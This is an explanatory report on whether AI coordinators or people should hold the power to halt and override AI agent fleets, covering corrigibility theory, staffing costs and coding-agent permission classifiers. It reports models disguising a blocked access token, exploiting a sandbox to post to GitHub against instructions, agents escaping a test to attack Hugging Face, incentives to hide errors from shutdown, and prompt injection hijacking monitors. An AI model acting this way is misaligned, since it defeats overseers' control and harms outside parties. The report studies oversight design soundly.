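# Competitive pressure to give AI systems, instead of people, the power to stop and override AI agents

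## What does it mean for only humans to hold the power to stop AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools or machines. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent may search a code base, edit files, run tests and send messages for hours before anyone looks at the result. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes such systems as acting toward complex goals "with only limited human oversight", and notes that companies already use them to produce software and conduct business. A company or armed force that runs many agents at once is the operator of an agent fleet and is responsible for what the agents do. It may add a coordinator, another AI system that assigns work to the agents, monitors them or can stop them.

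Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried something like this on a very small scale. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude first ran an office vending machine alone and lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. For a second trial, Anthropic used improved models and better oversight tools, and added another AI agent as "CEO". Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially. Wall Street Journal reporters then hosted the system in their building, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and management together, the trials don't show how much the second agent helped, but it did not prevent the mistakes at the Journal.

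Who can step in matters a good deal for a large fleet of AI agents, though it hardly matters for a vending machine. The operator of a large fleet has to decide whether only people should have that power.

### One faulty agent among fifty

Suppose a software company wants to delete old test files from a large code base. Its coordinator splits the job among fifty coding agents. One of them mistakes a folder of live billing records for test files and begins deleting it, several files a second.

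Four interventions are possible, and together they make up correction authority:

- halting the agent, so that it takes no further action;
- overriding its decision, for instance by ordering it to leave the billing folder alone and carry on elsewhere;
- undoing its actions, here by restoring the deleted files from a backup;
- withdrawing its access, so that the agent still runs but no longer has the credentials to delete anything.

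An operator can give these powers to different parties. For example, the coordinator might be allowed to halt agents while only an engineer can restore billing records. The power to restart a halted agent is separate and easy to overlook. If the coordinator can restart any agent an engineer halts, it can reverse the engineer's decision at any time.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish ending an agent's run from revoking its access to, say, financial credentials. They note that a halt can leave work half done. For example, an agent that stops while arranging a five-person meeting may have sent only two of the invitations. They propose that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that warns the two invitees, though they concede that the clean-up may sometimes need an agent of its own. They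 would also extend the power to halt an agent to every sub-agent it has launched. Otherwise, the engineer who halts the deleting agent could leave its sub-agents running and still deleting.

They also suggest that agents periodically time out until a person reviews and reauthorises them. Agents would then stop automatically on a timer, but a person would decide whether to restart them.

Approval before an action is a different safeguard. If an engineer had to approve each deletion, the billing records would stay in place until the engineer agreed. But Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have to work too quickly to consider each one properly. Approval also covers only the kinds of action that the operator thought to list. Correction can apply to anything the agent does, but it comes only after the first damage, which is why Shavit and colleagues say that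 actions reviewed only afterward should be easier to reverse. The two safeguards overlap when a refusal also blocks or ends the run. An approver who can only reject one request while the agent continues its other work cannot stop the agent.

### Who can stop an agent, and who can prevent a stop

Operators can divide correction authority between people and a coordinator in many ways, but four arrangements cover most of the range.

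| Arrangement | Who can stop an agent | Who can prevent or reverse a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only correction | People; the coordinator can only report a problem | People |
| The coordinator may halt, people may override | The coordinator or people | People, who can lift the coordinator's halts; it cannot lift theirs |
| The coordinator decides, people receive fallback cases | The coordinator; people only in cases that it passes to them | The coordinator in every case that it keeps; people in the others |
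| The coordinator's decision is final | The coordinator | The coordinator |

Under human-only correction, the coordinator in the example detects the deletions and alerts an engineer, but the agent keeps deleting files until she responds. The other three arrangements are all forms of delegated correction, because the coordinator may act without asking a person first. In one of them, the coordinator may halt agents but the engineer can override its decisions. It stops the deletions at once, and she decides afterwards whether the agent should resume. She can also halt an agent that the coordinator left running.

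Human fallback, a rule that returns a case to a person when the coordinator cannot settle it, gives her much less power. The coordinator will refer the question to her if it cannot tell whether the billing folder is live, but if it wrongly classes the folder as test data, she may learn of the loss from customers. If the coordinator's decision is final, she could watch the deletions on a screen and have no command that would stop them.

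The larger change is therefore between the second and third rows of the table. When an operator lets a coordinator halt agents, people are no longer the only ones who can stop them, but they still have the final say. Once people see only the cases that the coordinator chooses to refer to them, they have the final say only in those cases.

People can have less control than their formal rights suggest. Even under human-only correction, the engineer depends on the coordinator's alerts, and a missing alert prevents a stop about as effectively as a veto would. The right to override can also weaken without any change in the rules. If the coordinator makes thousands of decisions a day and nobody has time to review them, people end up handling only the cases it flags.

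"Final" here means final only within the operator's system. Shavit and colleagues want several parties to be able to turn an agent off, including the company that deploys it and the owner of the data centre or chips it runs on. Such a party could still stop the deleting agent, though perhaps only by stopping the other forty-nine as well.

### Corrigibility and the question of whose orders count

All four arrangements depend on the agent stopping when ordered to. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction rather than resist or evade it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report that they are broken. It also preserves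 the programmers' ability to correct it even as it creates new subsystems, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

An agent built to maximise some score can usually score more by continuing to run. Soares and colleagues study this in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's score comes from its task if nobody presses the button, and is a fixed reward, *c*, for shutting down if somebody does.

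Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's honest work scores 10 if nobody presses the button, that the agent scores *c* if someone does, and that the chance of a press is 50%. Honest work then has an expected score of 5 + 0.5*c*. If the agent can hide its errors, lowering the task value by 1 point and the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, or 8.1 + 0.1*c*. Hiding errors is therefore better than honest work when *c* is below 7.75. If *c* is too high, the agent has an incentive to get itself stopped. Behaving alarmingly enough to raise the chance of a press to 90%, with the same 1-point loss in task value, has an expected score of 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is better than honest work when *c* is above 10.25. Setting *c* at 10, the value of uninterrupted work, removes both incentives.

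Soares and colleagues similarly match the two payoffs in their simple case, but they knew of no proposal that met all their requirements. The calculation is the same whoever presses the button, so an agent with badly set payoffs has as much reason to hide its deletions from a coordinator as from an engineer.

Two later papers claim progress. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty, so preventing them should gain it nothing. Hudson tested this in simple grid worlds and on language models given the goal in their prompts, not on a working fleet of agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that a small set of values can satisfy the 2015 shutdown criteria, even for agents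 that replicate themselves. Its guarantee that the agent will be beneficial as well as corrigible assumes mild human vigilance, which is harder to maintain when fifty agents are at work.

Definitions of corrigibility differ on who may correct the agent. Soares and colleagues refer to programmers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) specifies "authorised humans", and contrasts a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, with a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Hudson requires only that changes come through "designated channels", which either a person or a coordinator could use.

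Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, has elements of both views. It asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI systems. But when one instance of Claude directs others, it takes the role toward them that a customer or user normally has, and it treats what they send back as information, not instructions. The agents would therefore give weight to a coordinator's order to stop, but not the other way around.

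The best reason for agents to accept correction only from people is that correction exists to catch faults nobody foresaw, and an AI coordinator may share those faults. Shavit and colleagues describe how a malicious instruction hidden in a document can hijack the agent that reads it, then hijack the AI monitor that reads the same text to check the agent, so the harm goes undetected. Two systems with similar training may also fail in the same way without an attacker. A person can be wrong too, but is less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

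On the other hand, a human may be too slow to correct an AI agent, or unable to judge whether it needs correcting. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, observe that experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell an AI system's blunders from its brilliant moves, and they expect worse in domains where AI systems act much faster than people can follow. They therefore consider "recursive supervision", in which AI systems supervise other AI systems, though they call the approach speculative. In Debate, the technique they single out as promising, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a human still judges between them. Tallinn and Ngo write mainly about evaluating behaviour, but their point about speed also applies to stopping an agent. If the deleting agent ignored its coordinator until a person confirmed the order to stop, the billing records would be gone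 by then.

These reasons conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different powers. Halting an agent by mistake usually means losing some work, though Shavit and colleagues mention emergencies in which shutting an agent down does more harm than leaving it on. An agent that wrongly refuses to halt can destroy the files. This favours agents that stop for either a person or an authorised coordinator, but it is a poor reason to let a coordinator block a person's stop order or restart what a person has halted. It also doesn't settle how groups of agents behave. Theorists who extended the "off-switch game" to several agents found that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

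### The competitive argument

According to the argument that human-only correction will not last, people are slow and costly in the role because each stop needs someone who is available and understands what the agent is doing. An operator that delegates the power to an AI coordinator therefore gains an advantage in speed or in the number of agents each employee can oversee. Its rivals must then delegate as well or fall behind.

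Tallinn and Ngo argue that once AI systems surpass people at strategic decisions, a system that doesn't have to wait for human decisions will outpace more closely supervised competitors. They see a limited precedent in high-frequency trading, where algorithms choose from a narrow range of predefined actions. Shavit and colleagues illustrate the pressure on rivals with a hypothetical software company that thinks a competitor is using coding agents without human supervision. Whether or not this is true, the company drops its own checks for fear of losing market share, although every firm would have preferred to go slower.

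Both accounts concern freedom for agents in general, and the power to stop them may not follow the same course. A coordinator costs money too. According to Shavit and colleagues, monitoring an agent with a second copy of the same model can double the computing bill, and price competition may push companies to monitor less. A fleet could then have almost no corrector, human or AI. Operators also don't have to follow their rivals. Tallinn and Ngo take up Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that self-fulfilling narratives partly drive AI races. If so, operators who expect a race help to start one.

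Each step needs its own evidence. Measurements of how long people take to notice and stop a faulty agent, and of what their attention costs, help assess whether people are slow and costly. Showing that a coordinator would do better requires direct comparisons with people, counting both the sound agents that each stops by mistake and the faulty ones that it misses. The record of what companies and armed forces have already handed over shows that they expected an advantage, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain. Testing the claim that rivals must follow requires looking at what competitors did after one of them delegated, and whether any law or agreement held them back.

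## What does it cost to send every stop and override to a person?

The cost of sending every stop and override to a person depends mainly on how long an agent can work before it needs someone and how long that person then spends on it. Robotics researchers had worked out how these two times combine by 2004, because they wanted one operator to control several search robots at once.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

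Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. They start from the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and compare it with the time each intervention takes:

fan-out = (time left alone + time per intervention) ÷ time per intervention

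A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs a minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten of them, a fan-out of ten. A car needs steering almost constantly, so its fan-out is about one.

This assumes that people lose no time moving from one robot to the next, which Olsen and Goodrich themselves doubt. They divide an intervention into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. Choosing and understanding take longer as the number of robots grows, and Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding puts an upper limit on fan-out however capable the robots become. An engineer with coding agents might have to read hours of logs before she can tell whether a deletion was a mistake.

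Software can choose the operator's next case, but this can cause problems. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a bad wheel. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress, this robot keeps returning to the top of the list, even though the operator's best choice is to abandon it. People may also need longer to understand a case when they don't know why the software picked it.

How long an agent can be left alone is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried giving robots random goals and timing them until they got stuck. These times were much longer than those they saw in actual use, because people stepped in early when a robot was heading for a dead end, or didn't trust it with a long errand. An operator that plans staffing from how long agents run unattended in tests could make the same mistake and hire too few people.

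*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested the formula in an experiment. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze and get out. Results were best with between four and six robots. Teams of eight fetched no more objects than teams of six, and people with six or eight robots left more robots behind in the maze. The formula gave a different answer for each team size. People with only two robots gave them more attention than they needed, which shortened the measured time that robots were left alone and made the predicted fan-out too low. Adding the time that robots spent waiting for help made the predictions vary less, but they were still too low. As teams grew, people also became worse at picking the robot that most needed their help.

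Fan-out is therefore a rough guide to staffing, and it covers only the average load. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes this average demand on attention from simultaneous demands, which create bottlenecks. An operator with enough people for the average load may still keep a faulty agent waiting when several agents need attention at once.

### A fleet of 1,200 agents

Suppose an operator runs 1,200 agents day and night (all figures here are illustrative). Each agent needs attention once every 8 hours, and a person takes 4 minutes to decide whether to stop it, override it or let it continue. One person can therefore oversee 120 agents (480 minutes ÷ 4 minutes), a number called the fan-out, so the fleet needs ten people on duty at all times. Together, the agents produce 150 cases an hour, or 600 minutes of work.

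Ten people could keep up only if they were busy every minute. Because cases arrive irregularly, the ten will sometimes be idle and can't make up the lost time later, so the backlog would keep growing.

A standard queueing model, M/M/c, estimates how much spare capacity the operator needs. It assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, that handling times vary randomly around their average (many short cases and a few long ones), and that *c* people serve a single queue. The average wait is then:

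chance that everyone is busy × time per case ÷ (people on duty − average number busy)

With 11 people on duty, there is a 68% chance that everyone is busy when a new case arrives, and the average wait is 0.68 × 4 ÷ (11 − 10), or about 2.7 minutes. With 14 on duty, that chance falls to 17% and the average wait to about 10 seconds.

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. The last column of the table assumes that the agent keeps acting every 5 seconds until somebody makes a decision.

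| People on duty | Full-time staff for round-the-clock cover | Average wait | Actions before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | about 46 | 2.7 minutes | about 81 |
| 12 | about 50 | 54 seconds | about 59 |
| 13 | about 55 | 23 seconds | about 53 |
| 14 | about 59 | 10 seconds | about 50 |

Adding staff shortens the queue, but a person still needs 4 minutes to judge each case. If the agent keeps working during that time, it takes 48 more actions, however many people the operator employs.

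The agent doesn't have to keep working, though. A person could pause it on opening the case, or the operator could let the coordinator pause it as soon as the alarm goes off. With 14 people on duty, about ten of the 1,200 agents, less than 1%, would then be idle at any moment. People would still decide whether each agent may resume. In this example, then, the operator can avoid nearly all the damage from delay by delegating only the power to halt. But people would still spend 4 minutes on each case, so the operator saves on wages only if it lets the coordinator settle cases.

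If the coordinator settles 95% of cases, people receive the other 7.5 an hour, which take half an hour of work. The operator still needs someone on duty around the clock. Keeping one person on duty takes about four full-time staff, and the average wait would be 4 minutes, longer than with 11 people handling everything, because half of those cases would arrive while the only supervisor was busy. Keeping two people on duty takes between eight and nine full-time staff and cuts the average wait to 16 seconds.

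Even this may be too optimistic, because a coordinator that handles the easy cases leaves people with the hard ones. If these take 8 minutes each instead of 4, a lone supervisor would have no spare time and the queue would grow without limit. With two supervisors, the average wait would be about 2.7 minutes. The operator would still need far fewer people than the original 59.

The model is least reliable when alarms share a cause. If a faulty software update made 200 agents raise an alarm at once, ordinary cases would still occupy an average of 10 of the 14 people, and the other four would need more than three hours to clear the 200 alarms. With only 11 people on duty, it would take more than 13 hours. Someone might recognise the common cause and stop all the agents with one command, but the operator can't count on that when each person sees one agent at a time.

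### When delegation pays

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can cost enough to undermine the main attraction of AI agents, which is that they work on their own. But saving on wages isn't enough to justify giving the job to an AI coordinator, which will sometimes leave a faulty agent running (a missed halt) or stop a sound one (a false halt). People make both mistakes too, so the savings should be weighed against how many more the coordinator makes.

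For each case that an operator considers delegating, let *W* be the wages saved, *K* the cost of running the coordinator and *q* the chance that the agent really is faulty. Let *D* be the damage that a quicker decision prevents when it is. The coordinator misses a fraction *m* more of the faulty agents than people would, at a loss of *L* each, and wrongly halts a fraction *f* more of the sound ones, at a cost of *F* each. Delegation then pays if:

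*W* − *K* + *qD* > *qmL* + (1 − *q*)*fF*

If the coordinator is at least as accurate as people in both respects, *m* and *f* are zero or negative, and the operator has little financial reason to keep people in the role.

Suppose a full-time employee in the example costs $100,000 a year. Moving from 14 people on duty to two then saves about $5 million, or roughly $4 for each case the coordinator settles. This leaves out, for now, the coordinator's running costs and the benefit of speed. Suppose also that one alarm in 100 involves a faulty agent. The coordinator's rate of missing faulty agents is 5 percentage points higher than people's, and its rate of wrongly halting sound ones is 2 percentage points higher. Each wrongful halt costs $50.

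The extra false halts cost about $1 per case, which reduces the saving from delegation to $3. The coordinator misses one extra faulty agent in every 2,000 cases, so delegation saves money as long as each extra miss costs the operator less than about $6,000. If a miss cost $1 million, delegation would save money only if the coordinator missed no more than three extra agents out of every 10,000 faulty ones.

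The main reason to delegate some cases and keep others with people is that some mistakes are easier to reverse. If an engineer can restore deleted test files from a backup in a few minutes, *L* is small and even a mediocre coordinator is worth having. For payments or live billing records, *L* could be far above $6,000. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rolling back an agent's work may be impossible once it has taken irreversible actions. An operator can apply the condition separately to each kind of case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends matching human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists factors that make an intervention feasible, including how often people must intervene, the effort required, the consequences of delay and the harm a wrong intervention could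 do.

The case for delegation is weaker when alarms are rare, because an operator that keeps anyone on duty must pay at least one person. A fleet of fifty agents that raised cases at the same rate would produce about six an hour, or 25 minutes of work. One person could handle them all, though some cases would have to wait. If the coordinator settled 95% of them and passed on the rest, the operator would still need that person. It would save almost nothing unless the employee could do other work between cases or the operator removed the human fallback altogether. The wage incentive depends heavily on fleet size and is strongest for the operators with the most agents.

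High stakes raise both sides of the inequality. If an agent causes damage gradually, by deleting files or placing a series of bad orders, a fast coordinator prevents much of it and *D* is large. Speed doesn't help if the damage comes from a single misjudgement that people would have caught, so the coordinator's extra misses do more harm than its speed prevents. Where both dangers exist, it may be best to let the coordinator halt agents while people keep the final say.

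Because the condition uses averages, it doesn't account for the risk that one weakness in the coordinator could affect all 1,200 agents on the same day, with a loss that the operator might not survive. *L* also covers only the operator's own losses. If customers or bystanders bear most of the harm and can't recover their losses, the operator will delegate too readily.

Human accuracy isn't fixed either. Shavit and colleagues worry about hurried approvers, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) raises the same concern, and it applies to alarms as well. With 11 people on duty, each is busy 91% of the time, compared with 71% when there are 14. An operator that saves money on staff may then find that its coordinator compares well with people, partly because the operator has overworked them.

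Costs may also fall without delegation if agents learn from being corrected. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) describes a simulated fleet of 100 robots with ten human supervisors, and measures the tasks completed per unit of human time. This ratio could rise during training, because the robots improved and the system learned when to stop asking for help. An operator whose agents improved in this way would get more tasks done per supervisor over time, and could keep people in charge of a growing fleet for longer than a fixed fan-out suggests.

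### How much oversight should an operator buy?

So far the number of cases has been fixed, but an operator can also choose which decisions reach a person. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a setting where the agent and the human learn together which decisions those should be. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the proposed action or shut the agent down. In every other combination the agent's action goes ahead. The agent and the human share one score, which falls whenever the agent does something unsafe, and by smaller amounts whenever the agent asks or the human oversees.

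Overman and Bayati prove that if the two players can behave safely at all, the safe strategies with the least oversight are stable, meaning that neither player can reduce oversight by changing strategy alone without giving up safety.

They tried this in a small grid world, where the agent had learned an efficient route before they put lava across it. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 points each for asking and overseeing. For a single step, a check is therefore worthwhile if it removes a risk of more than 0.4%. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the share of steps with an intervention fell from about half to 28%. The simulated human had no information about the goal and picked a safe move at random, so even a supervisor less capable than the agent could keep it out of the lava.

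An operator could not sustain anything near that rate in a large fleet. The 1,200 agents, each acting every 5 seconds, take 864,000 actions an hour. If they asked about only one in a thousand, people would receive 864 cases an hour instead of 150.

Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations in tool-use tasks, such as a request to place a trade that doesn't specify the amount. Language models played both the agent and the human in these tasks, so the results don't show how real supervisors would behave. A more serious limit for this report is that the human cannot override an agent that doesn't ask, a restriction Overman and Bayati chose to represent settings where forced intervention is too costly or impossible. Their result helps operators decide when a willing agent should consult someone, but operators still need a way to stop an agent that should have asked and didn't.

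The amount of review needed also depends on the quality of the agents. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest share of outputs that a reviewer must check to reach a target:

share to check = (target success rate − agent's own success rate) ÷ (agent's error rate × share of errors that the reviewer catches)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the outputs checked, and the target success rate is 80%. The reviewer must check at least 85% of outputs to reach that target. If the agent is right 75% of the time, the same reviewer needs to check only about 31%. Better agents can therefore save more human time than faster reviewers. If the target were 90%, the weaker agent could not reach it, because checking every output would raise the success rate only to about 84%. In such a case, Azevedo advises against giving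 the agent the task unless the operator can find a better agent, correct errors more effectively or split the task into easier parts.

Azevedo also describes a problem he calls masking. If an agent is right 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. Anyone who looks only at that work will think the agent is about 35% better than it is. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, but an operator that relaxed them because of the 90% figure would soon see accuracy fall to 67%. Operators therefore need to record how agents perform before correction as well as after, including when a coordinator does the correcting.

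These results cover only the checking of outputs, which is one part of correction authority, and the evidence for them is thin. Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations that use the theory's assumptions. The simulated agents don't adapt to the reviewer, and the reviewer catches the same share of errors no matter how many outputs it has to check, so an overworked reviewer would probably do worse than the formula implies.

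Economists would add that a coordinator also has to be managed. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a designer who chooses how many agents to run and how to reward them, and who can also employ an AI agent to supervise them. The supervisor doesn't decide whether to halt agents, but it does decide how much to spend on measuring the team's performance, which is part of the cost of oversight. In Ray's model, measurement gets harder at an increasing rate as the team grows, so under given rewards the supervisor of a larger team spends more on it. The supervisor also pursues its own reward, so the designer has to give it a reason to monitor well. Managing an AI supervisor may still cost less than the management problem it replaces.

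Ray's main result is that when measurement gets harder, a designer should mainly change the size of the team. The basic version has no supervisor. In that version, if measurement noise grows with the square of the number of agents, doubling the underlying uncertainty cuts the best team size by about 29% and leaves the rewards unchanged.

Operators that want people to keep correcting agents can also run fewer agents. With 600 agents instead of 1,200, the operator in the example would need only a little more than half as many supervisors. It would also get half as much work done, which is easier to accept if its rivals make the same cut.

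## What stopping power have companies already given to AI systems?

Coding agents offer the clearest record, because their developers publish how the controls work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before every file change and command. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans started in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

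Anthropic then made auto mode the default more widely. In September, its *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for enterprise customers. Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, and on 22 October Anthropic said most of its Claude apps would also default to auto mode within a week on individual and team plans.

### How auto mode works

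Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. With a few exceptions, it lets the agent read files and edit files in the project folder without review. Most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier. In the requests that Claude Code sends, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the text of files or web pages the agent has read. A malicious instruction hidden in a document therefore can't reach the classifier directly, which removes one route to the double hijacking that Shavit and colleagues described.

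By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks an agent from launching another agent without human approval or a sandbox, and from operating Claude Code's own controls.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Anthropic doesn't let users change these thresholds.

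This human fallback helps when an agent keeps attempting blocked actions or the classifier is too strict, but not when the classifier is too lenient, because only blocks count toward triggering it.

Some unattended runs have no user to fall back to. Anthropic says that in these runs, a blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, and Claude Code doesn't end the run no matter how many actions are blocked.

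Auto mode gives the classifier one part of correction authority, the power to override an agent's decision. The classifier can't halt the agent, undo its work or withdraw its credentials. A user can still interrupt the agent, approve most blocked actions or switch back to manual approval, so people formally keep final authority. But a user who relies on prompts learns only about the actions the classifier blocked.

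### What customers gain

Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, people using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), also published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

Both figures come from the vendor, and the customers behind the 25% figure chose to use the mode. Engineers who already ran agents heavily had the most reason to adopt it and might have shipped more pull requests anyway. A pull request is also only a proposal, which colleagues may reject. The ninefold figure is easier to believe but less informative, since a mode designed to ask fewer questions will interrupt less.

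It could still greatly increase fan-out. If an agent used to run for 4 minutes between one-minute interruptions, one person could supervise five agents. At 36 minutes between interruptions, one person could supervise 37 by the same formula. Actual use looks more modest. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. Something other than permission prompts must limit how many agents he runs, perhaps the time he needs to set tasks and read results.

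The benefit of auto mode is clearest overnight. Zhou started one agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Under manual approval, it would have stopped at the first command that needed his consent. Before auto mode came out, he had already built a substitute to reduce manual approvals, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and a person reviewed the sensitive ones over Slack.

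Anthropic also stopped charging customers on several plans for the classifier's computing. For those customers, the cost of running the coordinator, *K* in the condition for when delegation is worthwhile, has fallen to roughly zero.

### Users had already stepped back

Before the default changed, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most prompts concern harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do object when a decision seems worth their attention. But in an experiment for Anthropic, most of the 1,053 paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through.

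According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking for approval, and the rule was often broad enough to cover almost any command. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

OpenAI's engineers found the same habits among users of Codex, the company's coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed the agent to start another Codex agent with its safeguards off.

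So much of this history fits poorly with the usual picture of delegation, in which an AI system takes over from an attentive person. The classifier adds a check to sessions that would otherwise have bypassed all of them. It may not cover every such session, because users who had set a different default themselves keep it unless they agree to switch.

### OpenAI's reviewer and its session monitor

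Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It must request permission to act outside the sandbox. Under Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate Codex agent answers these requests.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. The agent takes 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 need review. The reviewer approves 713 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer way after four of the denials, and stops to ask the user after the other three. The user is interrupted three times instead of 720, in line with the researchers' overall estimate of about 200 times fewer interruptions. By April, Auto-review accounted for most of the computing that OpenAI's own staff used in the Codex desktop app.

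Repeated denials have a stronger effect in Codex than in Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex aborts the agent's current turn, without waiting for a person, after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

Users have limited power to overrule the reviewer. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it if company policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action. Claude Code has a similar class of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, and a user who still wants the action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. In both products an AI system can therefore enforce an organisation's rules against the user. But these vetoes only keep an agent from acting, and neither product gives an AI system the power to keep an agent running after a person has stopped it.

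Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss harmful behavior. Auto-review never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign. OpenAI saw similar behavior in a model built to work alone for very long periods. When a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later. In another case, the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox so that it could publish results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack.

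According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company responded by pausing internal access to the model and building a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can override the pause and decides whether the work continues.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out.

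### Can a lead agent shut down its subagents?

Claude Code can also run a team of agents, an experimental feature that is off by default. A lead agent assigns tasks and can ask a teammate to shut down. The teammate may agree, or refuse and explain why. If it agrees, it first finishes its current request or tool call, which Anthropic says can take time. In auto mode, the classifier also reviews the shutdown request and can block it before it reaches the teammate.

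Letting a teammate refuse to stop makes sense for an orderly finish, since a teammate halfway through a set of related edits may know better than the lead that stopping now would break the program. But a stop request that can be refused is a poor emergency stop, because a faulty agent that mistakes billing records for test data will also believe it has good reason to continue.

The user can stop a selected teammate with one key, without its consent. Anthropic also prevents teammates from approving permission prompts on the user's behalf, and its classifier treats any claim of approval relayed between agents as untrusted.

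Restarting a teammate is less tightly controlled. When the lead messages a teammate that is no longer running in the same session, Claude Code restarts it and gives it the message as its next instruction. An operator that wants a teammate stopped by a person to stay stopped should therefore test whether the lead can restart it.

| System | What the AI system can stop | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
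| Claude Code's auto mode | One action at a time | Interrupt the agent, approve most blocked actions or return to manual approval |
| Codex Auto-review | One action at a time, and the agent's turn after repeated denials | Approve one retry, which the reviewer may deny again |
| OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents | A whole session | Decide whether the session resumes |
| Lead agent in a Claude Code team | A teammate, if the teammate agrees | Stop any teammate directly |

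### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop a large group of agents but used it too late. The company was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find material there that would help them pass the test. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an independent research institute, found that about 700 agents attacked over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

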